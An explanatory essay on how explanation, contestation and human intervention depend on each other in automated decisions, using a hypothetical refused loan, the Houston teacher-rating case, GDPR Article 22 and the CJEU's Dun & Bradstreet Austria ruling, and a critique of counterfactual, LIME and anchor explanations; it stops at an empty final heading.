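# How explanation, contestation and human intervention depend on each other in automated decisions

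## What the three safeguards are and where they come from

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer systems to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare benefit. An automated decision is a decision about a person that such a system makes or largely determines. Many laws give the affected person three safeguards: an explanation, a right to contest the decision, and the intervention of a human who can change it. The decision-maker, which is the organisation that uses the system and answers for the result, must provide them. Data protection law calls the affected person the "data subject" and the decision-maker the "controller". Legislators tend to list the safeguards but seldom specify how they affect each other. Many scholars hold that the safeguards depend on each other, since a person who gets no explanation, for instance, has little basis for contesting the decision.

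### One refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a nurse applies online for a loan of €8,000. The lender's system gathers the input data: her answers on the form, her account history, and her file at a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts. A statistical model turns the data into a score, here an estimated 12% chance that she will fall behind on her repayments. Her score is above the 10% threshold that the lender's managers have set, so the system refuses the loan without any employee looking at the application.

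Each of these stages can go wrong in a different way. Suppose the input is false because the bureau put a previous tenant's unpaid telephone bill in the nurse's file, and that her score would have been 7% without it. The model might also be at fault, since it generalises from earlier borrowers she may not resemble. The threshold is a business choice, so it can't be true or false, but if it had been 15%, she would have got the loan even with the false entry.

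The safeguards apply after the decision. The lender sends her a notice of refusal. It also explains the decision, either unasked or at her request, and she learns that the unpaid bill counted against her. She challenges the refusal in writing and encloses a letter from the telephone company confirming that she never held the account. An employee with the power to grant the loan reviews the case and sends a final answer, either granting the loan or refusing it again. If it is refused again, she may still be able to turn to an outside body, such as an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

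### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

An explanation tells someone how and why a decision-maker or its system reached a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, sort explanations by timing and by whether they describe the system in general (the kinds of data it uses, its criteria, its purpose and the consequences to expect) or a single decision (which data counted in this person's case, and how heavily). Nobody can give the reasons for a decision before it is made, so before the nurse applies, the lender can describe only its system. Afterwards it can also tell her that she scored 12% because of the telephone bill. Wachter and colleagues allow one exception. If the model is simple, for instance linear, and the lender has disclosed all of it, an applicant could in principle work out her own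 result beforehand.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) calls an account of the individual decision "local" and an account of design choices, organisational processes and the reasons for deploying the system "global". A global account mostly serves what *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls justification, the defence of using a model on a whole population. Developers and decision-makers bear the burden of proof for justification and have to show that the model is reliable. But in a dispute over one decision, the affected person has to find the error. A lender with an excellent track record could still have refused the nurse by mistake.

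A system is opaque when the person concerned cannot understand how it works, whether because of secrecy, that person's lack of expertise or the nature of the model. Engineers can compute a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model by probing it from outside after the decision, changing the inputs and recording the outputs. They often use this method to produce counterfactual explanations, which state what different inputs would have led to a different decision, as in "without the unpaid bill, you would have received the loan". An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. If the lender wrote that it refused the loan because of the nurse's short time in her job, when the unpaid bill was the actual reason, the letter could be clear but still unfaithful.

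### Contestation and recourse

Contestation, or challenge, means that a person affected by a past decision demands that the decision-maker change it and states grounds for the demand. A complaint without grounds is not contestation, and neither is a new application.

The grounds for contesting a decision need not prove the case at the outset. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review (the triggering standard), from evidence that is enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). The nurse's bare statement that she never had an account with the telephone company might meet the triggering standard, and the company's letter might meet the overturn standard. Huang and Grote build the triggering standard into their definition of contestability, which is providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding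 that the decision-maker revoke the decision. They use "revoke" as shorthand for several remedies, including correction, reconsideration and rerunning the procedure.

Recourse is what a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time, assuming the present decision is correct. Suppose the nurse would also have got the loan if her income had been €4,000 higher. Both this and the statement about the bill are true of the model, and the lender could send her either one. She would respond to the income figure by taking on night shifts and reapplying, whereas the statement about the bill would lead her to discover that the lender had relied on somebody else's debt.

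According to Huang and Grote, the main difference is that recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. The parties also relate to each other differently. A person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as sound and trusts the advice that comes with it. A person who contests a decision suspects an error, which the decision-maker may prefer that nobody finds, for fear of liability or lost trust.

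Recourse and contestation also rarely depend on the same facts. Advice on recourse has to concern things that people can change, such as their savings or work experience. "Had you been three years younger, you would have got an interview" is useless as advice to a rejected job applicant, but it could be decisive in a challenge because it points to age discrimination. Huang and Grote therefore doubt that a single counterfactual explanation can serve both purposes. Although recourse does not overturn a refusal, they do not dismiss it, and they cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument (2020) that people can plan their lives only if they understand how to avoid an unfavourable decision.

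Other scholars define contestability more widely. Alfrink and colleagues (2023), whom Huang and Grote quote, include the possibility of human intervention in the concept. The narrow definition leaves open whether a challenge needs a human, whereas the wide one makes this true by definition, so no evidence could count against it.

### A human before the decision and a human after it

Human intervention means that a person with the authority to change the outcome acts on a case. An employee who only reads the refusal to the nurse over the telephone has not intervened. Review is the reconsideration of a decision by the decision-maker, an independent body or a court. Review and human intervention overlap but are not the same. A lender that deletes the false entry and runs the model again has reviewed its decision, though perhaps no person has exercised any judgment on the case.

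A human may also take part earlier. At many lenders, a loan officer sees the score or a recommendation to refuse, and then decides. Lawyers call a decision solely automated if no human took a meaningful part in it, which includes decisions where the officer approves every recommendation without reading it. An officer who does weigh the case changes what the affected person has to contest. Huang and Grote point out that a human can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one, so a challenger has to understand how the human used the model's output as well as how the model produced it. They analyse only full automation, which limits how widely their conclusions apply, since many fields formally require human sign-off.

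### From administrative law to the GDPR

The idea that a person facing an adverse decision should get reasons and a hearing is much older than computers and belongs to administrative law, which governs public authorities. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments without a prior hearing. The Court required notice with reasons, a chance to answer, and an impartial official who decides on the evidence and states the grounds. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also pairs a hearing with a duty to give reasons, in an article addressed to the EU's own institutions. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, read the EU's later rules on automated decisions as carrying core constitutional principles into an algorithmic society. Administrative law binds public bodies, however, so a private lender generally did not owe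 a refused customer reasons or a hearing.

French legislators went further in the bill that became the data protection law of 1978. The text from the Sénat's 1977–1978 session bars courts from basing any assessment of human conduct on an automated profile of a person. Public authorities and private organisations may use such a profile, but not as the sole basis of a decision. The next article combines explanation and contestation in a single phrase, giving every person the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

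The EU adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) describes this rule as a qualified right against certain fully automated decisions. According to Wachter and colleagues, the only safeguard Article 15 mentions is the opportunity to express one's views.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, replaced the directive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a decision-maker relying on contract or consent must take suitable protective measures, including "at least"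 the right "to obtain human intervention on the part of the ...", the right "to express his or her point of view" and the right "to contest the decision". If a law authorises the automation, that law must itself set out the protective measures.

Article 22(3) does not mention explanation. It appears in recital 71, a numbered paragraph in the preamble, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision. The recital repeats the rights in Article 22(3), with "challenge" in place of "contest", and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Wachter and colleagues quote a European Court of Justice judgment that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".

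Wachter and colleagues reconstruct the history of this wording from the drafts. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. The European Parliament wanted one in the binding text, so that a person could demand that a human assess the case and then demand an explanation of the decision reached after "such assessment". The Council, which represents the member states, kept human intervention and contestation in the article but moved the explanation to the recital, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues infer that legislators deliberately left the explanation out of the article, though lawyers dispute whether other articles of the GDPR provide the right.

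The move also made the phrase "such assessment" ambiguous. In the Parliament's draft it plainly meant assessment by a human, so the affected person would have received an explanation of what the human concluded. The recital refers to human "intervention" instead, so the phrase can now mean either the computer's evaluation or the human's.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer takes a meaningful part before the refusal, the nurse has no right under that article to contest the decision or obtain human intervention afterwards.

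The 2016 wording still applies in December 2026, but it is under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included a change to Article 22. An early Council draft appears to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. In October 2026 White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had settled its position and that the Parliament had yet to agree on one.

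### Six claims of dependence

Neither Article 22 nor recital 71 specifies how the safeguards relate. Scholars have made their own claims about this, most often that contestation requires explanation. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI systems, who thought the connection between explanation and contestation was important to making both effective. These are informed opinions, but they do not show whether people with better explanations win more challenges.

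Each of the three safeguards may need each of the other two, which makes six possible claims. "Needs" can mean that one safeguard fails without another or only that it works better with it. The table states each claim in the stronger, first sense, which is easier to refute, and gives a finding that would count against it.

| Claim | Supposed reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contestation needs explanation | Without reasons, a person cannot state grounds | People often win challenges without having received reasons |
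| Explanation needs contestation | Unless someone challenges it, a false explanation goes unnoticed | Audits catch false explanations without individual challenges |
| Contestation needs human intervention | Only a person with authority can act on the grounds | Automatic reruns with corrected data put wrong decisions right equally well |
| Human intervention needs contestation | A challenge tells the reviewer where to look and brings new facts | Routine checks find the same errors |
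| Human intervention needs explanation | A reviewer who cannot see how the system reached its result cannot find the fault | Reviewers who judge the case afresh correct just as many errors |
| Explanation needs human intervention | A person has to check the account against the case and answer for it | Explanations that no human has checked prove equally accurate and useful |

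## Why a challenge needs reasons

A person who contests an automated decision has to say what is wrong with it. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that a solid challenge needs arguments, arguments need knowledge, and knowledge needs information. A decision-maker who withholds that information therefore comes close to denying the right to contest. How much a person has to know depends a good deal on the grounds for the challenge.

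### Five grounds and what they require

The nurse whose lender refused her €8,000 might contest the refusal on any of these grounds.

| Ground | What the nurse might argue | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The unpaid telephone bill belongs to a previous tenant | The data that the lender used about her, and where it came from |
| Wrong rule | A telephone bill is a poor guide to whether someone repays a loan | The criteria and the threshold, the lender's reasons for them, and how accurate the model is for people like her |
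| Rule misapplied | The program counted the same bill twice | The rule, and the value it gave to each item of her data, in enough detail to redo the calculation |
| Forbidden factor | The lender marked her down for being a woman | Which factors counted, whether any of them stands in for sex, and what the system would have decided about a man with the same record |
| Relevant fact ignored | She has just signed a permanent contract | Which facts the system took into account, so that she can see what is missing |

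The applicant needs very little help to argue that the lender ignored a relevant fact, because she supplies the fact herself. To show that the data is wrong, she needs her file but no explanation of the model. To show that the lender misapplied its rule, she or someone acting for her must be able to redo the calculation, which few applicants could do alone. Huang and Grote assume that the challenger is a layperson, but they allow for experts who help her interpret the information she receives. They do not insist that this information concern the model's internal logic.

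Challenging the rule itself is harder still. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) recommends telling people about predictive multiplicity, which means that several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. If half of the equally accurate models would have granted the nurse her loan, the lender's choice of model decided her case. The lender could discover this only by training several models. The paper concedes that this might be a heavy demand, but argues that the right to contest may otherwise be meaningless, and that a decision-maker who cannot support a challenge perhaps should not automate the decision.

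Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *Contesting Automated Decisions*, lists the data and norms behind a decision among the things a challenger needs to see. He also lists two that are missing from the table: the context and further implications of the decision, and the people or organisations accountable for it. A person may not know whom to challenge, because one company often produces a score and another acts on it.

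### The Houston teachers

A public school district in Houston, Texas, dismissed teachers over scores that neither they nor the district could check. From 2011 to 2015 the district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program owned by the software company SAS. The program took the difference between the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests and the state average, then divided it by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over three school years it removed 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them.

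The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). Its claim relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a school district to tell a teacher the cause of her dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error. The district asked for judgment without a trial, but the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused on the due process claim (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). Judge Stephen Smith's reasons amount to a list of obstacles to showing such an error.

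SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district, which never audited the scores. The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them. It conceded that nobody could recompute a score from this material. The teachers' expert could not recompute one either, though he had far more access to the computer code than any teacher would get. Each score also depended on everyone else's, so a teacher would have needed the data behind all the scores to verify her own. The district had published a response to teachers who asked for a recalculation, saying that it would have to pay for a new analysis of the entire district and that this might change every other teacher's report.

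Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had questioned its director, but they could not learn from either whether someone had mixed up the samples. Similarly, a general account of EVAAS did not help a teacher find out whether her own score was wrong.

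Judge Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly, by its own method and from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching, because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. In the table's terms, the ruling protected challenges based on wrong data or a misapplied rule but gave the teachers almost no way to challenge the rule itself.

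The parties settled later in 2017, before a final verdict. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the national union, reported in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 towards the lawsuit's costs.

The teachers won their case without seeing the formula because they challenged the secrecy of the scoring, not any particular score. The case shows that some challenges are possible without an explanation, but a teacher who suspected an error in her own score had no way to find it. Nobody established how many of the scores were wrong.

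### The dispute over a right to explanation

Unlike American due process, the GDPR also binds private companies, but for years lawyers disagreed about whether it entitles people to the reasons for a decision. Goodman and Flaxman asserted in 2016 that it does, and Wachter and colleagues replied that it does not. Their case relied partly on recital 71 and the drafting history. Much of the rest relied on the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15, which oblige a decision-maker to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision.

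Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a decision-maker to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it obtains their data. No decision exists at that point, so Wachter and colleagues argued that the phrase can only mean a description of the system. They read it the same way in Article 15, which lets people request access to their data, although a person can make such a request after the decision. They called this a "right to be informed". They also objected to fining companies for breaching a duty that legislators had not clearly laid down. Still, they accepted that a court might one day read a duty to explain into the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires.

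Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, answered in the same year that the phrase does create a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the affected person, who presumably has no technical training, and proposed to test this by what she can do with it. At a minimum, it must enable her to exercise her rights, for instance by helping her tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. Selbst and Powles agreed that explanations also matter for a person's autonomy, but they thought autonomy was a poor test because nobody can say how much explanation it requires, and such a vague interest might lose out to a concrete one such as trade secrecy.

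Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. They argued that because a trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, a person with a complete account of the model and her own data can work out the decision. That is correct, but neither side of the debate thought that the GDPR requires a complete account. A lender might truthfully tell an applicant that it considers income, debts and payment history, and she would still not know why it refused her. The distinction therefore still holds for partial explanations, which are the ones people receive. Selbst and Powles are more convincing when they doubt that a bare list of factors is meaningful.

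Other scholars began with the right to contest, which is in the binding text and which nobody disputed. Bayamlıoğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), treats it as the core remedy and asks how much transparency it requires. He describes two layers. In the first, the affected person receives information that a human can understand, mainly under Articles 13 to 15. In the second, where technical complexity or business interests prevent this, institutions have to compensate through oversight, scrutiny of algorithms and design choices that make systems easier to interpret.

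Sarra draws on Roman law, where *litis contestatio* was the moment when the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute. On his account, contesting a decision means opening an exchange of arguments that ends in a judgment, which goes well beyond voicing an opinion. What an explanation should contain therefore depends on the challenge. One challenger may need a technical description of how the system reached its result, while another may need a justification of why the decision-maker used that system at all. A person who accepts the decision has no claim to a detailed explanation.

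*The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under the GDPR, disagrees on this last point. It argues that the information owed does not depend on the outcome, because people may want to verify a favourable decision too. Another difficulty with Sarra's approach is that the nurse cannot take a position in a dispute before she has heard of the telephone bill. The lender therefore has to give her a standard account first, and only then can she ask for an explanation that fits her challenge.

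### A contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the legal dispute in a case about a telephone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness, which had automatically assessed her finances as not good enough.

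CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

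After CK won the case, the company told her nothing new, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done its duty. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert asked for CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 30 to 39, say). The expert also asked for a list of the scores the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's answer. Anyone would need roughly this information to prove that a company had misapplied its own rule.

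The Vienna court also noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. It therefore asked the CJEU whether a person is entitled to check that an explanation is true. The court feared that, without this right, any company could supply incorrect information and the right of access would be useless.

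In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of the information due under Article 15 GDPR is to enable people to express their point of view and contest the decision (paragraph 55). If people could not understand the reasons before exercising those rights, the rights would not satisfy "in full" their purpose of protecting them (paragraph 56). Contestation therefore depends on explanation only in the weaker sense that it protects people less fully without reasons.

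In paragraph 57, the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, a Dutch commentary on the case, concludes from the mention of the result that the Court rejected the position of Wachter and colleagues. In paragraph 58, the Court defined the right as one to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

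Under paragraphs 59 to 61, an explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. The expert's formula alone would therefore not have been enough for CK. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used them. The duty to explain applies however complex the operations are.

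Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find that, for profiling like CK's, it is enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation could expose a forbidden factor or a false entry, but it would hardly help her prove that the company had misapplied its formula. Computer scientists have also found technical limits to such explanations.

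The Court held that people can check the accuracy of their data through the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1), and that the duty to explain the logic is additional (paragraph 63). Both rights also applied to the two contradictory results. If Dun & Bradstreet had never given CK the profile it produced for the operator, she could demand it as her own personal data (paragraph 64). The company also had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable score, by setting out how it reached the actual result (paragraph 65). The Court's formal answer was that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied (paragraph 66). The CJEU only interprets EU law in such cases, so the court in Vienna still had to decide CK's claim.

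### Trade secrets before a judge

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held in paragraphs 67 to 76 that the GDPR rules out such a provision. Data protection is not an absolute right, and courts must weigh it against the rights of others, including a company's interest in its secrets and the privacy of its other customers. A list of scores like the one the Vienna expert wanted might reveal those customers' data. But the weighing must not lead courts to refuse all information, and a national legislature cannot decide the outcome in advance for every case.

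A decision-maker that believes an explanation would reveal protected material must give that material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. She may never see the formula, but the decision-maker no longer makes the final decision about what to withhold from her.

Smith had faced the same conflict in Houston. He wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on secret algorithms in breach of due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The CJEU's solution instead lets the scoring continue and allows a judge or authority to examine the scoring model, which works only if they have the time and skill to understand it.

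### Metikoš's objection

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, fears that the right to an explanation will calm people without helping them win a challenge. He argues that because the CJEU regards technical material as unintelligible to laypeople, companies will select and write the explanations themselves, and they have good reason to write soothing ones. For some models, even an honest company can offer only an approximation, and different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model. He complains that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one, and that outsiders who cannot see the technical details can hardly check what a company tells them.

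Metikoš also expects companies to use the balancing procedure to delay, because authorities and courts are already overloaded. According to research on procedural justice that he cites, people can value transparency and participation even if they have no influence on the outcome. A friendly, sensible explanation might therefore satisfy someone who had good grounds for a challenge. This is plausible, but Metikoš gives no figures on people who dropped a justified challenge after receiving such an explanation.

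His complaint about accuracy goes too far legally. The CJEU required an account of the procedure "actually applied" and told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the gap between the actual result and the one it had disclosed. A fluent but false explanation does not meet that duty. The Court also said that a formula is not enough by itself, but it did not forbid courts to order its disclosure as well, though it quoted guidelines under which companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm.

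Sarra's argument is the best reply to the worry that companies will choose what to explain. If the explanation exists so that people can contest the decision, the company has to respond to the grounds of the challenge. A woman who alleges sex discrimination could reject a reply that discusses only her address. The CJEU did not go that far, but paragraph 55 of its judgment makes contestation the main purpose of the information, which gives national courts a basis for doing so.

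Metikoš also wants to keep the right. In his Dutch commentary, he accepts that people can still learn the main parameters of their profile and how different data would have changed the result, and he calls the right an important way to hold companies to account. He reports that courts have seldom accepted arguments based on trade secrecy or third-party privacy. They rejected such arguments from Uber, Ola and Twitter, although the bank Bunq persuaded a Dutch court that an explanation could help people evade its fraud detection. He hopes the CJEU will interpret the separate right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act more boldly, perhaps as a duty to use models that people can understand without a post-hoc explanation.

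His point about delay is harder to answer. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. Few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month. Mike (2026) likewise concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for disclosures to enable contestation, but insufficient without genuine human oversight and rights to challenge.

A duty to give true explanations also does not help a person who cannot tell when one is false. CK's case came to light as it did because her very good score contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her an equally false explanation with a poor score, the explanation would have matched the refusal, and the court in Vienna would have lacked its clearest reason to doubt it.

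## What explanation methods can show about a mistaken decision

An applicant can receive an honest explanation and still be unable to tell whether the lender made a mistake. The CJEU accepted that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed their result, and computer scientists have written several programs that generate these explanations. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König argue that three popular methods can prove at most that a model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case. They describe three other kinds of evidence that can overturn the decision itself.

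The nurse's rejected loan application can serve as a test case. The lender's model gave her a 12% chance of falling behind, and so an 88% chance of repaying. The lender approves only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 90%. Suppose she earns €32,000 a year.

### Three ways to explain one refusal

To compute a counterfactual explanation, an engineer first chooses a measure of distance that puts euros, months and unpaid bills on a common scale. A program then searches for the smallest change to the nurse's data that turns the refusal into an approval. The simplest programs try every value of one input at a time and keep the smallest change that works. Others use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and select among them. These algorithms find a close solution, but not always the closest.

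The program might find three such changes for the nurse. Her estimated chance of repaying would be 93% without the unpaid telephone bill and 90.4% with an income of €36,000. It would be 90.5% if she had asked for €8,200 instead of €8,000, which is odd because a larger loan should be harder to repay. Models trained on real data can show the same oddity. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on the records of 1,000 German borrowers and found a refused applicant who would have been approved if they had asked for 1,382 instead of 1,344. The model was poor. It judged 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

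LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around one case. A program invents thousands of applicants who differ slightly from the nurse and records the lender's estimate for each. It then runs a linear regression on the results to give every input a weight. The nurse might learn that, near her case, each additional €1,000 of income adds 0.6 percentage points to her estimate, an unpaid bill subtracts 5 points, and each additional €100 of loan adds 1 point. These weights describe the regression, which may fit the lender's model badly if the model's estimates curve or jump near her case.

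An anchor is a short rule that almost determines the decision in cases similar to the one being explained. The program picks a few of the nurse's characteristics, generates applicants who have them in common but differ in other ways, and calculates the share that get the same decision. It tries other combinations until this share, called the precision, is high enough. The nurse's anchor might be "an unpaid bill, an income below €36,000 and a loan of no more than €8,000", with a precision of 97%. She would learn that as long as those three facts held, changing her other data would rarely have led to approval.

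Running the same program twice on the same decision can produce different explanations. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives the lowest mark for stability, 1 out of 5, to LIME, Anchors and DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals at once. All three use random sampling or random starting points. ChatGPT drafted the marks and the researchers revised them. The marks are judgements based on earlier research, so they indicate a known weakness but do not measure it.

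### What counts as a mistake

A lender wants to know whether the nurse will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if the lender approves someone who will repay or refuses someone who will not. Since nobody knows in advance who will repay, the lender has to go by probabilities. Let *x* stand for an applicant's true data, *p(x)* for the share of people with such data who repay, and *τ* for the threshold. The epistemically correct decision is to approve if *p(x)* > *τ*.

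The lender does not know *p(x)* either. It has its model's estimate, *p̂*, and the data in its files, *x̃*, which may contain errors, so it approves if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*. For the nurse, *p̂(x̃)* is 88% and *τ* is 90%, so the lender rejected her. If 94% of people with her true data repay, the epistemically correct decision was to approve her.

Both kinds of correctness are relative to the lender's own policy. An applicant who considers a 90% threshold too strict, or the whole policy unjust, needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and in negotiation it helps to show a lender that it has broken its own rules.

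The two standards can give very different results. Suppose the telephone bill was the nurse's and the 88% estimate of repayment was exactly right. Refusing her would then be epistemically correct, although 88 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. The lender accepted the loss of these good customers when it set the threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a decision or a model can be open to challenge.

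| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact that the decision-maker cares about | The lender refuses the nurse, who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what the person's true data warrant | The lender refuses her although 94% of people with her true data repay |
| Somewhere contestability | The model produces a wrong decision for some possible applicant close to the person | The lender would wrongly approve somebody almost identical to her |
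| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some possible applicant close to the person | The model gives a similar applicant 95% instead of 99%, and the lender rightly approves either way |

If the data are correct, an epistemically wrong decision implies an error nearby, and that error implies an inaccurate estimate nearby. The reverse inferences do not hold. Nearly every model makes some errors, so finding one near the nurse's case is weak evidence that the decision about her was wrong.

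### Why the three methods stop short

Selbst and Barocas suggested in 2018 that people could contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense. The nurse, for instance, would object that nobody becomes a safer borrower by asking for more money. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea under conditions favorable to it. They pair each explanation method with a suitable intuition, assume that the intuition is correct, and ask what follows if the explanation contradicts it.

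Counterfactuals can suggest a mistake if we accept the intuition that people with almost identical data should get the same decision. The nurse was refused at €8,000, but an otherwise identical applicant would be approved at €8,200. If both should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. The mistake may be approving the other applicant, in which case the consistent remedy is to refuse both.

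Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the point with an imaginary lender that uses a single input between 0 and 1. An applicant's true chance of repaying equals the input, so somebody at 0.3 has a 30% chance. The lender approves applicants whose estimated chance is at least 50%. Its model wrongly estimates that the chance rises from 0% to 100% as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0% as the input goes from 0.5 to 1. The lender therefore approves people between 0.25 and 0.75, when it should approve those at 0.5 or above.

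An applicant with a 20% chance of repaying (0.2) is refused, while a counterfactual applicant at 0.26 would be approved. (The paper puts the counterfactual at 0.25, which its own rule would refuse.) The common-sense view that the two should be treated alike is correct, but the error is in approving the counterfactual. The lender was right to refuse the actual applicant, who has only a 20% chance of repaying.

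LIME's explanations can be checked against the intuition that a favourable characteristic should never count against anyone. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME correctly gives the input a negative weight, because the model's estimate falls as the input rises around that point. Common sense calls for a positive weight, and the estimates are indeed wrong. At 0.55, for instance, the model estimates 90% when the true figure is 55%. Yet everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 is rightly approved, so LIME has revealed bad estimates where there are no bad decisions.

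Even this weaker conclusion requires LIME's straight line to fit the lender's model well. The line's average squared error has to be smaller than the variance that the suspicious input contributes to the line. If the invented applicants' loan amounts have a standard deviation of €200, and the line gives loan amount a weight of 1 point per €100, then loan amount contributes a standard deviation of 2 points. The line's typical error must therefore be below 2 points. Otherwise, the strange weight may come from the approximation rather than from the lender's model.

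Anchors can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. In the imaginary case, an applicant at 0.55 is approved, and the anchor is that everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 is approved. Intuitively, an input below 0.5 is reason enough to refuse. That intuition is right, and it shows that an approval at 0.49 is wrong, but the approval at 0.55 is correct.

This last counterexample is less convincing because the common-sense rule does not cover the applicant at 0.55. Suppose that a clean record on earlier loans were always sufficient for approval, and that the nurse had such a record. The decision to refuse her a loan would then be wrong, which is a stronger conclusion than that there is an error somewhere. She could show this from the rule and her record alone, without an anchor. In practice such rules have exceptions, as Freiesleben and colleagues note. For example,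 a very high salary may seem reason enough to lend, but large debts can outweigh it.

The other intuitions have exceptions too. A lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement. Very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment, so more income does not always mean less risk. An applicant whose intuition is wrong cannot conclude anything from a conflict between that intuition and the explanation.

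The argument covers three methods and three intuitions, and the wider claim that other explanation methods would do no better is a conjecture. The argument also concerns what can overturn a decision. Huang and Grote's triggering standard is lower than the standard for overturning one, and a refusal that would become an approval if the nurse borrowed €200 more could reasonably meet it.

### A hundred equally good models

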